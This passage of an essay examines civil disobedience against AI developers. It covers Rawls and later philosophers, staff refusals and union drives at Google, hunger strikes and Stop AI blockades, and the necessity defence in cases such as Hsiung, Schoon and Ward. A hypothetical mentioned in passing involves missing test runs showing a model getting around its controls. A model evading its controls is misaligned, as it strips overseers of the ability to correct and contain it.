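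By this test, the lawful ways of restraining frontier developers in general were not exhausted in early December 2026. The auditors' deadline had not passed, the November suit had barely begun, and a new Congress was a month away. But the lawful ways of stopping a single release can run out quickly. In variant B the developer is too small to be covered by SB 53, has broken no law and has promised no audit. If it plans to release the model tomorrow, an outsider who learned of the missing runs could write to the company, tell a reporter or ask a judge for an emergency order. By the evening, the outsider might have no lawful way left to stop the release.

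## Refusal, protest and blockade as civil disobedience

An outsider who has run out of lawful ways to stop a release could still break the law openly, for instance by sitting in the company's doorway until the police arrive. This would be civil disobedience, which is deliberate, principled lawbreaking intended to change a law, policy or practice. Opponents of AI development disagree about whether to use it. The campaign group Pause AI rejects lawbreaking. Fortune (2026) reports that two activists who wanted to break the law left the group over this disagreement and founded Stop AI in 2024.

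### What makes disobedience civil

Most philosophers start from the definition that Rawls gave in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, an extract from *A Theory of Justice*. On his account, civil disobedience breaks the law in order to change a law or government policy, and it is:

- public, so people do it openly and give fair notice;
- nonviolent;
- conscientious, so it rests on sincere beliefs about justice and not only on self-interest;
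- done with a willingness to accept the legal penalty;
- addressed to the majority's sense of justice.

These features all help to persuade. It is hard to convince strangers that a crime was an act of principle, and someone who acts openly and waits for arrest gives them some evidence that it was. Accepting the penalty doesn't require pleading guilty, since on Rawls's account the accused may still contest the charge in court.

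An act can fit this definition and still be wrong. Rawls thought civil disobedience was normally justified in a nearly just democracy only if it opposed a clear and substantial injustice and ordinary political appeals had failed. He added that groups with equally good claims may have to hold back if the constitution could not survive all of them breaking the law at once.

Opponents of AI have the most trouble meeting the demand for a clear injustice. Rawls had in mind wrongs that anyone can see, such as denying a minority the vote. He excluded most disputes over economic policy because they depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs". The question of whether a new model could kill people also depends on such beliefs. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected to anti-nuclear protest on similar grounds. Robert Goodin replied that the line between justice and policy is arbitrary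 and that people may also disobey for the common good.

Goodin seems right that a danger can be serious enough to justify disobedience even if nobody's vote is at stake. But Rawls's worry still counts against protesters who can't show the public what the wrong is. In variant A, the protesters can point to the company's false safety summary without asking anyone to accept a forecast about AI.

The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee and Candice Delmas later loosened Rawls's account in different ways, which they describe in their joint Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Civil Disobedience*. Brownlee keeps the idea that civil disobedience communicates a sincere conviction, but drops several of the other requirements. She allows people to act secretly if they take responsibility afterwards, as Edward Snowden did after leaking documents about American surveillance, and she thinks some violence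 may be compatible with civil disobedience. She still expects people to persuade their opponents rather than coerce them. She also defends a moral right to civil disobedience, even for people whose cause is mistaken.

Delmas prefers a narrow definition of "civil" and defends some acts that fall outside it. She calls principled lawbreaking "uncivil" if it is covert, evasive, violent or offensive. Examples include hiding migrants from the authorities and many government leaks. She argues that the usual reasons for obeying the law, such as a duty to support justice or to help people in danger, can also create a duty to resist injustice, sometimes by uncivil means. Each kind of uncivil act still needs its own defence.

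### Four things that protest can mean

Lawful protest needs no special justification in a democracy. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) describes a protest by about two dozen people outside the technology conference on 17 September 2026. The rally left passers-by free to listen or keep walking.

Conscientious refusal means declining to take part in something one believes is wrong, whether or not one wants to change anyone's mind. Marshall Cohen's *Civil Disobedience in a Constitutional Democracy* gives the example of a young man who secretly avoids the draft. He can achieve his purpose without anyone finding out, whereas civil disobedience is a form of protest and needs an audience.

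Persuasive disobedience breaks a law to get the public's attention, and direct disobedience physically stops the activity it opposes. A single act, such as blocking a doorway, can have both aims. *Civil Disobedience* (Suber, 1999) lists appealing to the public's conscience and forcing opponents to negotiate among the purposes of civil disobedience. Philosophers also use "direct" for breaking the law one opposes, as Rosa Parks did on a segregated bus. Almost nobody protesting against AI can do that, because the complaint is usually that no law forbids the activity.

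### Refusing to do the work

The engineer who found the missing test runs could refuse to help with the release. Refusing is easier to justify than any kind of disobedience, because an employee who turns down a task usually breaks a contract at most, while Rawls was writing about people who defy a legal order, such as soldiers. Rawls also didn't think a refuser always had to try other remedies first, because nobody has to take part in a grave wrong while waiting for an appeal. The engineer's reason would be much like Davis's, that they should not contribute to a serious wrong.

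Refusal by one person may achieve nothing, since a manager can reassign the task. Rawls observed that if enough soldiers refuse to fight, an unjust war may become impossible to continue. Staff at AI companies have recently tried to act together, mostly over military contracts rather than the release of unsafe models.

In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", employees of Google and OpenAI asked their companies to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance inside the United States or for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had already refused both uses. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported hundreds of signatures, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later reported almost a thousand.

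In April 2026 more than 580 Google employees, including over twenty directors and vice-presidents, signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military AI work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) quotes their statement that AI systems "can centralize power" and make mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*, they also argued that because classified networks are cut off from the internet, Google could not see how the military was using its models and would have to trust the Pentagon.

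Google signed the deal within days. The deal allows the Pentagon to use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. In 2018, by contrast, Google dropped Project Maven, an earlier military contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition and several resigned. Current and former staff told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have since weakened their position. The resignations in 2018 may also have mattered, because employees who only sign a letter ask the company to refuse but keep working there themselves.

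In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked Google to recognise two unions. Their demands included an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Their wider campaign includes "research strikes", in which they would stop work on core products such as Gemini. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff influence had always depended on making controversial projects too costly to continue.

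Google said in May that it valued constructive dialogue, but it did not recognise the unions. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the body that settles such disputes in Britain, for a ballot that would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union official's complaint that management treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". The company said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December organisers expected a vote soon among about 1,200 employees.

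A contractual right to refuse some work would help people who can't afford to resign. Many countries give doctors and nurses a similar right to refuse particular procedures. An employer could fairly object that it can't plan its work if anyone may decline any task at any time. The contract could answer most of that objection by listing in advance the kinds of project employees may refuse, such as weapons or surveillance. To protect an engineer who has good reason to think a model's safety assessment is false, the list would also need to include releasing that model.

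People who resign in protest may also be unable to explain why. DeepMind staff objected in November to a lifelong ban on criticising the company, fearing that the ban could silence warnings about AI. Google said it would ease the terms for new hires, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). That change would not by itself release people who had already signed.

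### The hunger strikes of September 2025

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories, according to The San Francisco Standard (2025). Two days later he called on Anthropic's managers, directors and employees to stop their "reckless actions" at once and to repair the harm already done. He also wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI might threaten human existence, and call for an end to AI development.

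Reichstadter stopped after 30 days because his body was beginning to shut down. Amodei had not responded, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026).

Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter began his. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day (Dazed, 2025). Trazzi asked for much less than Reichstadter did. He wanted DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would release no more frontier models if the other leading laboratories also stopped. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) notes that neither company immediately responded to its request for comment.

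A hunger strike on a public pavement ordinarily breaks no law, so it is lawful protest rather than civil disobedience, but it can still put heavy pressure on the person it addresses. Gandhi considered fasts that apply moral pressure persuasive, and hunger strikes coercive and violent. A useful test for telling them apart is whether the other side can refuse without becoming responsible for a death. Reichstadter and Trazzi could each stop at any time, and Reichstadter did so without getting what he had asked for, which makes his strike look more like an appeal than a threat.

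A company has a reasonable case for not giving in to a hunger strike, because doing so would encourage more people to starve themselves, including some with bad ideas. That is a reason not to halt research on demand, but a much weaker reason to refuse a meeting. It hardly applies to Trazzi's request, since Hassabis could have explained in a few sentences why he agreed or disagreed with a conditional pause.

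### The Washington arrests

On Monday 10 August 2026, more than thirty students entered the lobby of the Gallup Building in Washington, which houses an OpenAI lobbying office. They unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held signs accusing the company of buying their senators. After two hours, police arrested thirteen of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). Wilkins does not report any convictions.

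The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT had organised the protest as part of a campaign in over twenty states to make politicians "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of the organisers, said her friends had chosen to risk arrest. She spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and technology companies that keep buying elections.

This comes close to Rawls's model. The students acted openly, and Wilkins reports no violence by them. They seem to have expected arrest, and they were addressing voters and politicians. Their complaint about elections also fits Rawls's theory better than a warning about extinction would, because he thought people could properly break the law to defend basic liberties, including political equality. Their complaint about jobs fits less well, because it depends on a forecast and on economic policy. They also probably had an alternative to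 breaking the law in August, since congressional elections were less than three months away.

The students could not have stopped OpenAI's research by occupying a lobbying office, because models are not trained there. They interrupted other people's use of a lobby for two hours. Four days later, demonstrators in pink "AI agent" vests carried balloons into the lobby of OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and sang "Happy Rogue Day to OpenAI". *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the protest drew national attention. Protesters who mainly want attention can sometimes get it without stopping anyone from working.

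### Why stopping the work needs a stronger reason

Civil disobedience that aims to persuade leaves the decision to voters and legislators, who can consider the protesters' message and reject it. People who block a company's doors until it gives in make the decision themselves for as long as the blockade holds, and customers waiting for the product and citizens who voted for looser rules get no say. Some critics call this a kind of blackmail by a minority that failed to persuade the majority.

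If a strong conviction were enough to justify blocking a developer's doors, it would also justify blockades by the other side. Some people sincerely believe that slowing AI down will cause deaths by delaying new medicines, and by the same reasoning their conviction would justify blocking the office of a regulator who wanted to slow developers down.

Defenders of blockades can answer that nobody voted for the release either. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said at a Stop AI press conference that AI companies had in effect put a gun to everyone's head and expected people to accept it. Martin Luther King came to believe that appeals to conscience were not enough without what he called "constructive coercive power". But southern officials kept many of the people King led from registering to vote. His argument is therefore weaker for American opponents of AI,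 most of whom can vote and had just done so in November 2026. It regains some force if the harm would come before a new Congress could act.

A better argument for a blockade is that it might keep a choice open. A company can postpone a release by a week and still go ahead, but it may not be able to undo a disaster. A judge who grants a temporary order reasons similarly, but can also hear the company's answer and require the plaintiff to post a bond covering the company's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. Blockaders normally do neither. To justify direct disobedience, they would need good evidence of a particular danger, a deadline that no official could meet, and a realistic chance that the delay would prevent the harm. They would also have to stop once somebody with authority took up the matter.

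Strikers withhold only their own work, while blockaders also keep other people from theirs. That interference sets direct disobedience apart, rather than the amount of harm or delay it causes. As the philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out, a lawful strike by ambulance workers can hurt more people than minor vandalism does. Similarly, a research strike at DeepMind could delay Gemini longer than a morning's blockade would.

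### Whether a company is a proper target

Rawls defined civil disobedience as an attempt to change the law or government policy, and an AI company is not a government. Other philosophers extend the idea to private bodies such as banks, laboratories and universities. Michael Walzer extended it to the sit-down strikes of 1936–37, in which American car workers occupied their employers' factories. *More on Civil Disobedience*, a reply to Walzer in *Dissent*, agrees that the definition should include such "mildly coercive acts".

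The car workers had no vote on the rules their company made for them, and an AI company's own staff are in a similar position. Outsiders don't work under the AI company's rules, but they may have to live with the risks it takes, and they can't escape them by changing jobs or refusing to buy the product. This seems enough to make the company a proper target for protest, though it isn't enough to show that outsiders are entitled to shut it down.

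Protesters can also argue, within Rawls's definition, that their real target is the government. His definition allows people to break one law, such as a trespass law, to protest a different law or policy. California's SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face, and protesters could hold a sit-in at OpenAI to demand that legislators close the gap. The company's building is a sensible place to do this because passers-by can see at once what the protesters want the state to regulate.

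There are strong objections to a long blockade of a company over a dispute with the legislature. It burdens the company's staff and neighbours, no one voted to impose that on them, and protesters who want to move a regulator could sit down outside the regulator's office instead. These objections are much weaker against a two-hour sit-in in the company's lobby, because democracies already accept marches that hold up traffic for an afternoon.

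Protesters have the best case for civil disobedience when a regulator has ignored the danger. If the regulator has no power to act, they should direct their protest at the legislature that could grant that power. If the regulator has examined the evidence fairly and found it weak, a blockade is an attempt to overrule its judgment.

### Locking the doors

Suppose a dozen people learn about the missing test runs and chain themselves across the front doors of the engineer's company on the morning of the release. They damage nothing, leave another exit clear so that nobody is trapped, give their names and wait for the police. *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025) reports that members of Stop AI similarly chained themselves to the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices to keep employees from going to work. One member accused over a February 2025 blockade said she was willing to accept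 the consequences.

The dozen act in public, without violence and ready to be punished, as Rawls's account of civil disobedience requires. They haven't given notice, but several later philosophers think that requirement unreasonable, because the police would prevent the protest. Their purpose is the main difficulty, since Rawls wrote that civil disobedience may warn people but "is not itself a threat", and that interfering with other people's liberties obscures its message. The dozen probably meet his definition if they chain themselves up for an hour so that reporters will ask about the missing runs. But if they mean to stay until the company cancels the release, they are closer to what he called militant obstruction, which he thought could sometimes be justified but did not try to defend.

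The dozen must also satisfy Rawls's conditions for justification. In variant A the false summary is a clear wrong, but they should normally go to the state attorney general first. In variant B there may be no official to tell, but it is harder to show the public a clear injustice. Their case under Rawls would be strongest in variant A, after the attorney general had ignored a well-documented complaint.

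Brownlee's account is more permissive about methods. The dozen could chain the doors secretly at night and still be civil if they took responsibility in the morning. But her objection to coercion leads to much the same result as Rawls's theory, since an hour's interruption can be part of an argument, while an indefinite blockade is an attempt to coerce the company. The moral right to disobey that she defends might protect them from punishment for the hour's interruption even if they were wrong about the model. It would equally protect people who chained the doors of a safety regulator for an hour.

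For Delmas, the dozen's action could be justified even if it wasn't civil. They could appeal to the duty to help people in danger, but that appeal would depend on whether locking the doors helps anyone. It probably doesn't, because companies train and run their models in data centres that may be hundreds of miles from the office, and an employee can release a model from a laptop at home. The dozen would keep the receptionist and the cleaners out, but the company could still release the model on time.

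## The necessity defence in court

Police would probably arrest protesters who chained themselves across an AI company's doors, and prosecutors could charge them with trespass. The protesters might then plead necessity, arguing that they broke the law to prevent a greater and imminent harm and had no lawful alternative. If the plea succeeds, they are acquitted even though the prosecution has proved the crime. Judges have kept the defence narrow for that reason, and few protesters get to put it to a jury.

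### What a defendant has to show

No California statute sets out a general necessity defence. Judges developed it case by case, and in the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hsiung* (2026) they repeat the usual list of elements. The defendant must show that:

1. they broke the law to stop something seriously bad from happening;
2. no adequate lawful option was open to them;
3. the crime did not cause more danger than it averted;
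4. they honestly believed that they had to commit it;
5. a sensible person in their position would have agreed;
6. they had not played a large part in causing the emergency themselves.

California's standard jury instruction, reproduced in Justia's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity*, also requires that the defendant acted "in an emergency". Jurors hear the instruction only if the judge finds substantial evidence for every element, so without it for even one element, the judge can keep the whole defence from them.

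The dozen could say that they learned of the missing test runs last night and that the company plans to release the model this morning, which sounds like an emergency. But someone who blockades an AI company because superintelligence may arrive within a few years can't name a date. A 2013 California opinion, excerpted by the legal-research company Alexi, repeats an earlier court's view that breaking the law to pre-empt a future, "necessarily speculative threat to life" is the greater evil.

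California courts also look for threatened physical harm. Mass death would qualify, but the dozen need evidence that this model threatens it. The missing runs show a model getting around its controls, and a judge might decide that this is not enough to show a threat to anyone's life.

Defendants find it just as hard to show that they had no lawful alternative, because a judge can nearly always think of one. The dozen could have asked a court for an emergency order or called the attorney general. They would have to explain why neither could have worked before the release.

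The defence also requires a causal link between the crime and the harm averted. California's list doesn't include this separately, but an act that can't prevent a harm can hardly be necessary to prevent it. The dozen's defence probably fails on this requirement, because an employee can release the model from home while they sit in the doorway.

The other elements are easier to establish. The dozen did not build the model, and they left an exit clear, so they created little danger. They can also point to leading researchers and company executives who have publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, which is good evidence that their fear is sincere and not absurd.

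Even a defendant who meets the whole list can lose because of what the legislature has decided. Judges will not treat something as an evil if the law deliberately allows it. The judges in *Hsiung* discuss several earlier California cases, which show how this and the other limits work:

| Case | What the defendant did | Was necessity available? |
|---|---|---|
| *People v. Lovercamp* (1974) | Escaped from prison to avoid an imminent sexual attack | Yes, under strict conditions |
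| *In re Weller* (1985) | Trespassed in protest at a plant that made nuclear missiles | No; the protesters did not show that they lacked a lawful alternative |
| *People v. Garziano* (1991) | Committed crimes while demonstrating outside an abortion clinic | No; abortion was a protected right |
| *In re Eichorn* (1998) | Slept in a park, against a city ordinance, because he was homeless | Yes; he had evidence that he had nowhere else to sleep |
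| *People v. Youngblood* (2001) | Kept dozens of cats to save them from being put down | No; state law allows shelters to put cats down |

Both successful defendants were trying to get themselves out of immediate trouble. *Weller* is the case closest to an AI blockade, because those protesters also feared a catastrophe that might kill millions and could not say when it would come.

A prosecutor could use *Youngblood* against defendants who oppose AI, arguing that the legislature weighed the danger when it passed SB 53 and let developers continue building models. The defendants might answer that SB 53 shows the state takes the danger seriously, but the legislature chose disclosure as the remedy.

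The Model Penal Code is more generous. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published this model statute in 1962 for states to adopt if they wished. Under section 3.02, a person may commit what would otherwise be a crime if:

- they believe it is necessary to avoid a harm or evil to themselves or somebody else;
- that harm is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent;
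- no other law provides a defence or exception for the specific situation;
- the legislature has not plainly meant to rule the justification out.

The Code does not require an emergency, and the harm need not be physical. A sincere protester easily satisfies the first condition, and if the feared harm is human extinction, it clearly outweighs a trespass, although the court, not the defendant, decides which harm is greater. The last condition would be the obstacle, and lawyers would argue over whether a law like SB 53 meets it. The Code also has no legal force until a legislature enacts it, and some states tightened it when they did. New York, for instance, requires an imminent injury and an emergency.

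### People v. Hsiung

Wayne Hsiung is a former corporate lawyer who co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights network. Its members carry out "open rescues", in which they enter farms without permission, film the animals and take away those that seem to need a vet. The California Court of Appeal ruled on his case on 30 April 2026. The ruling is the most detailed recent account of how California's necessity defence applies to people who plan a protest, although the case had nothing to do with AI.

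Starting in July 2016, Hsiung entered Sunrise Farms, an egg farm with about 800,000 hens, several times and filmed birds that looked sick or injured. A vet told him that the footage showed severe overcrowding and visible illness. Hadar Aviram, a criminal law professor, gave him a written opinion that rescuers should be able to plead necessity. Hsiung and his colleagues complained to the district attorney and the sheriff, who did nothing. On 29 May 2018 he led several hundred activists to the farm, showed an owner Aviram's opinion, and stayed when the owner told them to leave. Some of the activists carried out chickens.

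In June 2019 activists from the same network went to a duck farm, where some locked themselves by the neck to the processing line. The line started moving unexpectedly, and workers stopped it before anyone was badly hurt. Hsiung had given legal advice beforehand and led a vigil outside, but did not take part in the lockdown.

The trial judge did not let Hsiung plead necessity. She held that the defence covers only harm to people, and that in any case a planned action is not a response to an emergency. A jury convicted him in November 2023 of two trespass offences and one conspiracy offence, and he served about half of a 90-day sentence, according to *Can you trespass to save a chicken?* (Roemer, 2026).

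On appeal, the judges did not decide whether animal suffering can ever justify a crime, because they found that Hsiung's defence failed anyway. They first considered the activists' planning, which included consulting lawyers, hiring a vet and training groups for different tasks. Both actions also took place around the time of an annual animal-rights conference. The judges defined an emergency as something unforeseen that calls for immediate action, and thought these events could not fit that definition.

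The judges then considered whether Hsiung had lawful alternatives. In California, anyone can swear before a magistrate that animal cruelty is happening at a particular place, and the magistrate must then issue a warrant to search it. Hsiung said he and his colleagues had contacted the authorities dozens of times, but there was no evidence that he had made this kind of complaint. The judges therefore questioned his claim that he had no legal means left.

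The courts' treatment of planning is open to criticism. An engineer who learns on Monday that a dam will burst on Friday has time to plan, but that does not make the dam less dangerous. A lawyer supporting Hsiung told Roemer that cruelty "does not stop being an emergency simply because it is ongoing". The rule may also favour people who act on impulse over those who first check their facts and ask a lawyer. However, two years of preparation are good evidence that there was time to try something lawful. Planning seems most relevant as evidence about alternatives, and Hsiung's case was weak on that point in a way that careful planning could have fixed.

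Opponents of AI development can partly distinguish their position from Hsiung's on whether they had legal alternatives. No California law requires a magistrate to order a search of an AI laboratory because a member of the public has sworn that it is dangerous, and the attorney general may ignore a complaint. An AI protester who has written to every relevant official and heard nothing would have a better claim than Hsiung to have run out of options, but would still have to show an emergency.

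The judges ended this part of their opinion with a passage from *Weller*, the missile-plant case. According to the passage, history may come to see some unlawful protests as necessary, but protesters must be ready "to bear the short-term consequences of their actions". On this view, a court that rejects the defence has not decided that the protest was wrong.

### An honest mistake about the law

Hsiung still won most of his appeal because of a different defence, mistake of law. Ignorance of the law is usually no excuse. But some offences require a specific intent, meaning a further purpose beyond doing the prohibited act, and an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked it. Conspiracy requires specific intent, as does entering property to interfere with a business, but refusing to leave private property does not.

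Hsiung had two lawyers' opinions that necessity would protect rescuers. The opinions were wrong, but if he honestly relied on them, he may not have had the criminal purpose that conspiracy and interference require. The trial judge had let jurors hear only about a narrow statute on giving food and water to confined animals. The appeal judges ruled that jurors should also have heard about his belief in necessity. They reversed the conspiracy and interference convictions, allowed a retrial on both, and upheld the conviction for refusing to leave.

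| Charge | Specific intent? | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy to trespass by refusing to leave | Yes | Reversed; retrial possible |
| Trespass by refusing to leave | No | Upheld |
| Trespass with intent to interfere with a business | Yes | Reversed; retrial possible |

The legal advice helped to defeat Hsiung's necessity defence because it was part of the planning, but it was also the main evidence of an honest mistake.

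The judges rejected the prosecutors' argument that the two defences contradict each other. Prosecutors had said that nobody can believe both that they must break the law and that they are not breaking it, but a person can know that trespass is a crime and still believe that the law makes an exception in an emergency.

The California attorney general's office objected to the ruling in a filing that Roemer quotes, complaining that "a belief in necessity is now a defense" and that defendants could therefore escape conviction by appealing to their own moral code. This overstates the ruling's effect, because a defendant needs an honest belief that the *law* permits the act, and someone who breaks a law on principle because they think it is wrong has no such belief. The office's better argument is that jurors may find it hard to tell these two kinds of defendant apart.

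In *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, a law-firm note for farm owners, Simpson suggests that a legal opinion an animal-rights lawyer wrote to reach a desired result will probably undermine a claim of good faith. Simpson also advises that refusing to leave is the easier charge to prove and can still bring up to six months in jail and a fine of $1,000.

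Both sides asked the California Supreme Court to review the decision. The court appears to have refused, since its results for 29 July list the case as denied (California Supreme Court, 2026). Trial judges across California must follow the opinion unless the court also granted the attorney general's request to depublish it, which would stop lawyers from citing it.

### The Stop AI blockade

Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, planned to plead necessity for blockading OpenAI. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors* gives the prosecution's account. On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. The protesters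 refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

Before the trial, Kaufmyn's lawyer, Rose Mishaan, subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that her lawyers hoped to issue it again, and that the trial would last about ten days if the judge allowed the necessity defence and would be shorter otherwise. She cited Altman's remark that the worst case for AI is "lights out for all of us".

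If Altman had repeated the remark under oath, jurors might have accepted that she feared a significant evil and had reason to, but these were the easiest elements for her to prove. He was much less likely to testify that the evil was imminent in February 2025 or that a chain on his company's door would prevent it.

The offer of the pavement also made her defence harder, because she could have warned the public lawfully from a few feet away. If she wanted to stop the work, protesting on the pavement would not have done that, but she then had to show that closing one office entrance would make a difference. The blockade was on a Saturday, when presumably few people were at work. However, she had fewer lawful routes than a protester has now, because SB 53 did not yet exist.

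In June 2026, a jury convicted her of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The public accounts of the trial do not establish whether the judge let the jury consider necessity. The district attorney's statement does not mention the defence. *הראשונה בעולם* ("The first in the world"), a 2026 report by the Israeli outlet ynet, says the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law. The jurors may have heard the necessity argument and rejected it, or this may only be a journalist's interpretation of the verdict.

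The reports also differ slightly on her sentence. According to ynet, she received 14 days and would serve about half because of how California counts time in custody. Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026) gives 14 days less time already served, or about a week. International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) calls it a seven-day term starting on Friday 14 August. The article reports that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. It is unclear whether she has appealed.

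*Hsiung* came out some weeks before Kaufmyn's conviction and was relevant to it in two ways. The chain and padlock suggest planning, which would have counted against a claim of emergency. But trespass with intent to interfere with a business is the offence for which Hsiung could plead an honest mistake. To use that defence, Kaufmyn would have needed evidence that she thought the law allowed the blockade, such as a lawyer's advice. Rawls would count her willingness to accept the consequences in her favour, but a prosecutor could use it to suggest that she knew she was breaking the law.

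### Schoon and Ward

California's judges decide each necessity claim on its evidence. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the federal appeals court for the western states instead barred a whole class of protesters from using the defence. About thirty people had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, in December 1989, where they chanted, splashed fake blood around and refused to leave. They were protesting against American spending on El Salvador's government, which was then fighting a civil war.

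The appeal judges called this indirect civil disobedience, because the protesters opposed a policy by breaking laws they had no objection to. They held that the necessity defence is never available for it, and gave three reasons. A policy that Congress has lawfully adopted is not a harm that courts can recognise. A sit-in at a tax office cannot end a war by itself, since it works only if it persuades someone else to act. And protesters always have a lawful alternative, because they can petition Congress to change the policy.

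In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals ruled that a climate campaigner should have been allowed to argue necessity to a jury. Ken Ward had closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in October 2016. The trial judge did not let him use the defence. His first jury could not agree, and a second convicted him of burglary. The appeals court overturned the conviction because he had offered enough evidence on each element of the defence for a jury to consider, including evidence about the damage that climate change does and about his decades of lawful campaigning, most of which had failed. The court did not decide whether his act was necessary.

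Two differences help explain the results. Washington's version of the defence requires the defendant to have reasonably believed the crime was necessary to avoid or reduce a harm, and does not list imminence as a separate element. Ward also stopped some oil from flowing, while the Tucson protesters could only hope to persuade Congress. In 2021 the Washington Supreme Court similarly allowed George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, to argue necessity after he blocked a railway line in Spokane to protest against coal and oil trains.

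An AI blockade falls somewhere between the two. It targets a private company, not an act of Congress, so part of *Schoon*'s reasoning does not apply. But if the protesters mainly hope to persuade legislators to ban superintelligence, they depend on other people's decisions as much as the Tucson protesters did. Chaining an office door is also closer to a sit-in than to closing a pipeline, because the models run elsewhere. *Schoon* does not bind California state courts, though a state judge may find it persuasive. It would bind a federal judge in San Francisco if protesters blocked, say, a federal building.

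Philosophers usually find it easier to justify a protest that persuades than one that forces an activity to end. In these cases, the necessity defence favours the second kind, because a protester who stops a harm directly has a stronger causal link to preventing it than one who asks the public for help. This makes some sense, since the defence exists for emergencies such as rescuing a child from a burning house and was never meant to license protest. But it awkwardly gives those who commit the mildest and most symbolic offences the weakest claim to the defence.

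*Schoon* and *Ward* reflect a real disagreement about the role of juries. Supporters of *Ward* trust jurors to hear the evidence and apply common sense. Critics reply that twelve people in one county would be deciding climate or AI policy for everybody, and that a jury in the next county might decide the opposite. The critics are right that verdicts could be inconsistent. But *Ward* falls well short of letting protesters set policy, because a jury that hears the defence can still reject it, and a judge can still insist on evidence for each element.

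### Defences and verdicts in England

English law has a similar defence, duress of circumstances, which requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury. In 2021 the Court of Appeal held that it did not apply to a group who had locked themselves together around a deportation flight at Stansted Airport, although it quashed their convictions on another ground. Protesters accused of damaging property have more often relied on other defences, and judges have narrowed those too.

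In September 2026 Daniel Knorr and Noah Crane appeared at Oxford Crown Court for spraying orange paint over the Radcliffe Camera, an eighteenth-century university library, in October 2023. They wanted the government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects. Just Stop Oil (2026), the campaign they supported, reports that before the trial Judge Gledhill ruled out defences of "proportionality and belief in consent". He also indicated that he could suspend their sentences if they pleaded guilty, and warned that they might otherwise go to prison. They received suspended sentences.

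Proportionality here means the argument that convicting someone would interfere too much with their right to protest. The defence of belief in consent comes from the Criminal Damage Act 1971, which protects a person who honestly believes that the owner would have agreed to the damage if the owner had known of it and its circumstances. Climate protesters used to argue that owners would have consented if they had understood the climate crisis. In 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that the "circumstances" do not include the merits of the protester's cause, so most protesters can now make little use of this defence.

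Some juries have nevertheless refused to convict. In October 2025 a jury in Salisbury acquitted three Just Stop Oil supporters who had sprayed orange powder on Stonehenge. In February 2026 a London jury acquitted six Palestine Action activists of aggravated burglary over a break-in at a site near Bristol run by Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company. The jury could not agree on whether they had committed criminal damage. Aggravated burglary involves carrying a weapon, so the jurors may have concluded only that the activists had brought their tools to break equipment and not to hurt people. Prosecutors could still seek a retrial on the undecided charges.

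### Why an acquittal sets no precedent

The Stonehenge verdict came eleven months before the Oxford case and concerned similar acts, but it did not bind the Oxford judge. Courts follow earlier rulings on points of law, which appeal judges give with written reasons. Juries give no reasons, and their discussions are secret, so nobody can find out whether some of the Salisbury jurors thought the protest justified or others doubted that the powder did any damage.

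Jurors can also acquit against the evidence. In 2023 Trudi Warner, a retired social worker, stood outside a London court with a sign telling jurors that they had a right to acquit according to their conscience. The following year the High Court refused to let the government's lawyers pursue her for contempt. But a jury's acquittal sets no precedent, so a different jury can convict the next protester on the same facts.

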